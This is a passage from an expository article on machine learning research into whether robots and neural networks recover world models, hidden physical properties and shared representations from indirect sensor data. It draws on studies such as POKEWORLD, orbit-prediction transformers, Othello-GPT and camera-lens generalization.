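AAWR starts from demonstrations, most of them imperfect. A second network, the critic, estimates the *advantage* A of each recorded action, meaning how much better it is than the average action in the same situation. The robot then learns to imitate the demonstrations, weighting each action by exp(A/β), where a smaller β puts more emphasis on the best actions. During training, the critic also receives information that the robot lacks, such as the object's true position. The critic's estimates help the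 robot learn which movements lead to success, but the robot still has to learn to look for the information it lacks. The robot doesn't learn a world model or a description of its camera.

A robot that has to search for an object shouldn't simply copy an expert that already knows where the object is, because the expert never demonstrates how to search. In simulation, a robot with a camera on its wrist learned through AAWR to scan the workspace, and it found and picked up the object in 100% of trials. When the robot instead copied such an expert, its success rate levelled off at 80%. The expert always went straight to the object, and its imitator learned to move towards the middle of the workspace, which failed when the object was in a corner outside the camera's view.

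Hu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to pick up an object without a camera, using only its joint positions and the object's initial position. After additional practice, AAWR succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 55% for the same method without the critic's extra information. Plain imitation of successful demonstrations reached 41%.

In four other tasks, a real robot arm used its wrist camera to search shelves and cabinets for a toy. When it found the toy, a general-purpose robot model, π₀, took over and tried to grasp it. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the task. "Fixed search" is a hand-written program that checks every hiding place in turn.

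| Task | AAWR | Without extra information | Fixed search | π₀ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, first version | 44.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 16.7 |
| Bookshelf, second version | 44.4 | 16.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Bookshelf and cabinet | 40.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 10.0 |
| Bookshelf, cabinet and floor shelf | 50.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The fixed search completed one task more often than AAWR and got a higher score for searching in two, although Hu and colleagues write that AAWR consistently outperformed the alternatives. Most of the percentages look like counts out of 18 or 20 attempts, so the difference between 40% and 45% may be a single attempt. AAWR's clearest advantage over the fixed search was speed. It averaged 27 to 46 steps, depending on the task, while the fixed search averaged 105 to 297.

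AAWR scored between 73% and 92% for searching, much higher than its completion rates. The robot earned points for bringing the toy into view, approaching it and keeping it in view. Many of the failures therefore probably happened after the robot had found the toy, when π₀ tried to pick it up.

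## What trained models recover from indirect data

The robots that learned to search shelves got better at finding toys without learning a world model. In experiments, networks that learn by predicting often retain only what their predictions require, although we might expect them to discover more about the world behind their sensors.

### Objects that look the same

*Physion++* (2023) found that video models with standard training did not spontaneously infer hidden properties such as mass and elasticity. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), Tan, Xu and colleagues built a simulated test, POKEWORLD, to find out what determines whether a model learns such properties. A round finger pokes an object on a flat surface. The object always looks the same, but its mass, drag (how quickly it slows as it glides) and stiffness (how hard it pushes back when the finger presses into it) change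 from one episode to the next.

The sensors provide a small image, the finger's position and velocity, and a touch signal that includes the peak force within each time step. If the touch signal gave only the average force over each step, it would lose the brief shock of the impact, and nobody could recover the stiffness even from the raw readings.

Tan and colleagues used the LeWorldModel recipe to train world models with about five million parameters, separately varying which signals each model received and which it had to predict. They froze the models and trained small networks to estimate the hidden properties from their internal states. For comparison, another network estimated the properties directly from sensor data. The table shows R² for recordings in which the finger touches the object. An R² of 0 means the estimates are no better than guessing the average.

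| Inputs | Prediction targets | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Internal states | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Images, finger, touch | Internal states | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Images | Internal states, finger | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Images | Internal states, touch | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Images, finger, touch | Internal states, finger, touch | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Direct estimate from sensor data | None | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

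Receiving the touch signal made no difference unless the model also had to predict it. A model that had to predict touch learned about stiffness even when it received only images, presumably because the images show how the finger rebounds. Tan and colleagues explain that, with a squared-error loss, the best forecast is the average outcome given the information available to the model, so a property improves the forecast only if it changes that average. Stiffness strongly affects the peak force but hardly affects where the object goes.

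The same reasoning applies to things the camera can see. A model that received only images and predicted one step ahead lost even the object's position, with an R² of 0.04. The object usually stays where it is, so leaving out its position barely increases the prediction error, and the regularizer controls how the internal states are spread out but not what they represent. Also training the model to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead raised R² to 0.89, because a push has a large effect on the object's position over that time.

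The low scores for drag have two causes. First, recordings of contact rarely include a free glide, so even the direct estimate reaches only 0.41. Second, the model did not keep the information about drag in a form that could be recovered with a linear formula, even when the sensors provided it. In recordings of glides, a network estimated drag from the same inputs with an R² of 0.99, while a linear formula applied to the internal states of the model with every input and target reached only 0.13.

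### Knowing the mass without using it

A model can also encode a property without using it in its forecasts. Tan and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's predictions for an object when it is pushed and when it is left alone. The difference should depend on the object's mass. They gave the models the object's position and velocity, and trained one version on extra targets that isolate each hidden property. For mass, the target was based on force divided by acceleration.

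The extra targets raised the R² for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push varied with mass at only 23% of the correct rate, up from 5%. The relative error of the predicted effect was about 0.7 with or without the extra targets. Predicting the same average effect for every push would have given an error of 0.51. Even a model that received the true mass, drag and stiffness had an error of 0.65.

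The training target also mattered. Tan and colleagues froze the model with the extra targets and trained new output layers on simulated pushes. The error was 0.34 when these layers learned to predict future internal states, and 0.19 when they learned to predict the effect of the push. The same change also lowered the error to 0.19 in the model without the extra targets, although its predictions hardly depended on mass. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a property correctly. In another test, drag could be read almost perfectly from a model's internal states, but the model still predicted longer glides for objects with more drag.

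Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on recordings of a real robot arm. The sensors included a camera and a wrist force sensor, and the test tasks were not in the training data. An untrained network preserved the current force with an R² of 0.91. After training with the same inputs but without force as a target, R² fell below zero. Adding the arm's pose and the force to the targets kept R² at 0.88.

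The model with these targets could also predict the force 0.4 seconds ahead, with an R² of 0.47 when trained on 2,947 episodes and 0.40 when trained on 800. Assuming that the force stays the same gave 0.31. The model without force as a target had an R² below zero with both training sets. These results cover a narrow range of data and a small model, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that larger video models may retain more physical information by default.

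### Orbits without gravity

A network can predict almost perfectly and still fail when a new task depends on the laws behind the data. In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed turns that were possible, but their routes implied a map with streets that don't exist, and the models handled detours poorly.

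In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

They then tested how the model generalizes from a little new data. A model that organizes orbits by the planets' masses, positions and velocities should easily learn simple functions of these quantities. They trained it further on 100 small data sets, each with a different function. The model often gave similar answers for very different physical states, and different answers for similar states.

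Vafa and colleagues also trained their model to predict gravitational force, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of the five samples produced a different formula. When they gave a model the true physical states instead, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

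The strange formulas are good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence that the transformer learned five other laws, because a program that searches for a formula will return one even if the predictions are merely inaccurate.

### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own label. This loses little precision, but the labels don't show which positions are close together, so the network has to learn from the orbits that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001.

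Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned the bins' positions. A linear formula could recover a bin's position from the model's internal representation of it with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points. In a simpler test with sine waves, doubling the number of bins meant that the model needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

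They then trained small transformers directly on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that the models would learn to tolerate their own errors. What the models represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

- With 100 positions, a linear formula could recover the shape and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, and the gravitational force with about 0.9.
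- With two positions, the result was reversed. R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian model predicted more accurately over long periods because it uses many positions, which makes it less sensitive to noise.

For one planet and a fixed sun, the planet's position and velocity give the same information as its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel. The choice between these descriptions matters when something new happens. If the planet were a spacecraft that fired its engine, a Newtonian model, which is based on forces, could add the thrust to gravity. A model that continues ellipses would need a rule for how thrust changes an ellipse, and its training data contain no examples. Liu and colleagues speculate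 that the Newtonian model would generalize better to unfamiliar situations.

Liu and colleagues showed that a transformer can represent gravitational force with suitable inputs and memory. They only looked for forces inside the network, so the repaired model might still fail Vafa and colleagues' test. Their task was also easier, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every system and the force depended only on the planet's position. Vafa and colleagues varied the masses.

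### Reading a game board from a list of moves

Text can also act as an indirect sensor. A list of moves in the board game Othello doesn't show the board, but together with the rules it determines where every piece is. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists, without giving it the rules. They found that small networks could recover the board from the transformer's internal states. When they changed an internal state so that it represented a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

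Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they could read the board well with a linear formula if they labelled pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two labellings.

Vafa and colleagues applied their test to Othello. They assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board and trained their models further on a few examples. A model that had learned to base its predictions on the board should give the same answer for different lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards.

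On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating the same board consistently, about the same as one without that training, at 0.71. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.84 without the training. Some other types of network became more consistent after learning to play, but less able to distinguish boards.

The models tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right. Grouping boards this way helps predict one move but not a whole game, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later.

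These findings are compatible with those from Othello-GPT. A network may store enough information to reconstruct the board, as the earlier studies found, and still rely on other features when it learns a new task. POKEWORLD showed a similar gap between the information a model contains and the information it uses.

### Do different models converge on one reality?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models become more alike as they become more capable, which they called the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses brain data to test a version in which images, text and brain activity are all projections of the same underlying reality. If this version is correct, a language model and an image model could reach similar descriptions of the world through very different sensors.

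Researchers can't compare the models' internal representations directly, because each model has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. One measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each input in both models and counts how many are the same. Another, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other.

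*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why such scores can be too high. Unrelated representations can get different scores depending on how many dimensions they have. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 such pairs, so chance will inflate the highest score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores for randomly mismatched inputs. CKA then largely stopped growing with model size, but larger models still matched more closely in which inputs they placed near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the distances between those neighbours didn't match in the same way.

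This seems to favour Gröger and colleagues' weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that correcting the highest score over many layers can itself remove a trend in CKA, and concludes that convergence on a larger scale is still unresolved.

Part of the difficulty is that the hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it can't be true or false until someone does. Suppose two models each describe 500 inputs using 768 numbers per input. If we count them as equivalent whenever a linear map turns one set of descriptions into the other, almost any two models will pass, because a linear map in 768 dimensions can match 500 arbitrary points. If we require all distances to match exactly, hardly any will pass. Whether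 two models agree therefore depends on which differences we allow, as with identifiability.

### Agreement from shared habits

Even when models really do represent things similarly, the similarity may not come from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The CKA between models with random weights was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained models. The untrained models had learned nothing about reality, so their similarity must have come from their design and inputs. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the remaining agreement to shared architecture and data.

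Models trained on the same data can all inherit the same distortion. Suppose 5% of sheep are black, and writers mention the colour of 80% of the black sheep they describe but only 2% of the white ones. If they described 1,000 sheep, they would mention the colour of 40 black ones and 19 white ones. A model that relied on these mentions would estimate that about two thirds of sheep are black. A hundred models trained on the same texts could agree on this wrong estimate.

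Agreement between an image model and a language model is better evidence, because photographs and texts usually distort the world in different ways. But the two kinds of data can share a distortion. If people prefer to photograph black sheep and then write captions for the photographs, black sheep will be overrepresented in both the images and the text.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but asks what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures are not enough to answer this, and suggests that a stronger hypothesis would have to consider how models use their representations in tasks. Actions could help test this, since two models that agree about existing photographs may disagree about what happens when someone pushes an object. *Platonic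 Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the effects of actions, an area it describes as largely unexplored.

### When the camera gets a new lens

Changing a sensor tests more directly whether a network has separated the world from its sensor. In *Rethinking Camera Choice*, Xue, Min and colleagues (2026) ran this test on robot arms that learned from demonstrations and saw only through wrist cameras. The arms' networks turn images directly into movements, so they have no explicit world model.

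The first experiment compared a fisheye camera with an ordinary one. The fisheye distorts the picture but covers a wider angle, 235 degrees instead of 90 in the simulations. Across six simulated tasks with detailed backgrounds, robots with one fisheye camera succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 34% for robots with one ordinary camera. When the robots also received measurements of their own position, the success rates rose to 75% and 62%. The ordinary camera's main weakness was therefore probably that it showed too little of the surroundings for the robot to work out where its arm was, which did more harm than the fisheye's distortion.

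Xue and colleagues trained robots with one simulated fisheye lens and tested them with five others. The robots succeeded much less often with some of the new lenses. The researchers say this happened because the robots had learned to judge distance by how large objects appear in the picture, which depends on the lens.

Suppose a cup 30 centimetres away is 80 pixels wide through the old lens. A new lens that makes everything a quarter smaller shows it 60 pixels wide, which is how the old lens would show a cup 40 centimetres away. The robot therefore reaches too far. Its gripper's fingers also look a quarter smaller, so a robot that compared the cup with its gripper would avoid the mistake.

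To encourage such comparisons, Xue and colleagues randomly enlarged or shrank each training image, which improved success with all the new lenses. According to the research notes *The lens is a fittable parameter* (2026), the score with a 220-degree lens rose from 0.0025 to 0.60.

This training teaches the robot to ignore the overall size of the picture, but not how a particular lens works. If a new lens shrinks the edges more than the centre, comparing a cup near the edge with a gripper near the centre will still mislead the robot. Xue and colleagues call the problem partly solvable in their introduction and effectively solved in their conclusion, and the first description fits the results better. Another approach, suggested in the research notes, is to measure the real lens with a checkerboard and build its exact distortion into the simulator. The robot can then train with the right lens,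 but only because a person has supplied the perception model.

### Does competence require a world model?

A robot may perform very well with one lens and fail when the lens is changed, so success with one sensor doesn't show that the robot has separated the world from that sensor. Success may still show that the robot has a world model. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals must contain one, in the sense that we could work out the environment's transition law from the agent's choices.

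Suppose pressing a button opens a door with a probability that the agent knows but we don't. We let the agent choose between two goals: that the door opens more than 60 times in 100 presses, or that it opens at most 60 times. A competent agent will choose the more likely one. If we repeat the choice with other thresholds and the agent switches goals at about 70, the probability must be about 70%. Goals that involve more presses give a more precise estimate. An agent that only has to achieve goals one step ahead doesn't need to contain a model of such probabilities.

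The theorem is compatible with the CartPole experiments, where a planner could earn high rewards despite poor predictions. Balancing a pole is a single goal, but the theorem requires near-optimal choices for many complicated goals, including ones nobody would normally set.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the environment's full state, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. We can't remove the first assumption by treating the agent's complete history of readings and actions as its state. A history only gets longer, so the agent could never return to an earlier one, and the third assumption would fail.

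The theorem assumes full observation, so it also doesn't address how to divide a model into environment and sensor. At most, it shows how one reading leads to another. In the squaring sensor example, an agent would make the same choices whether the sensor or the law of motion caused the uneven effect of a push, so we couldn't tell which from its choices.
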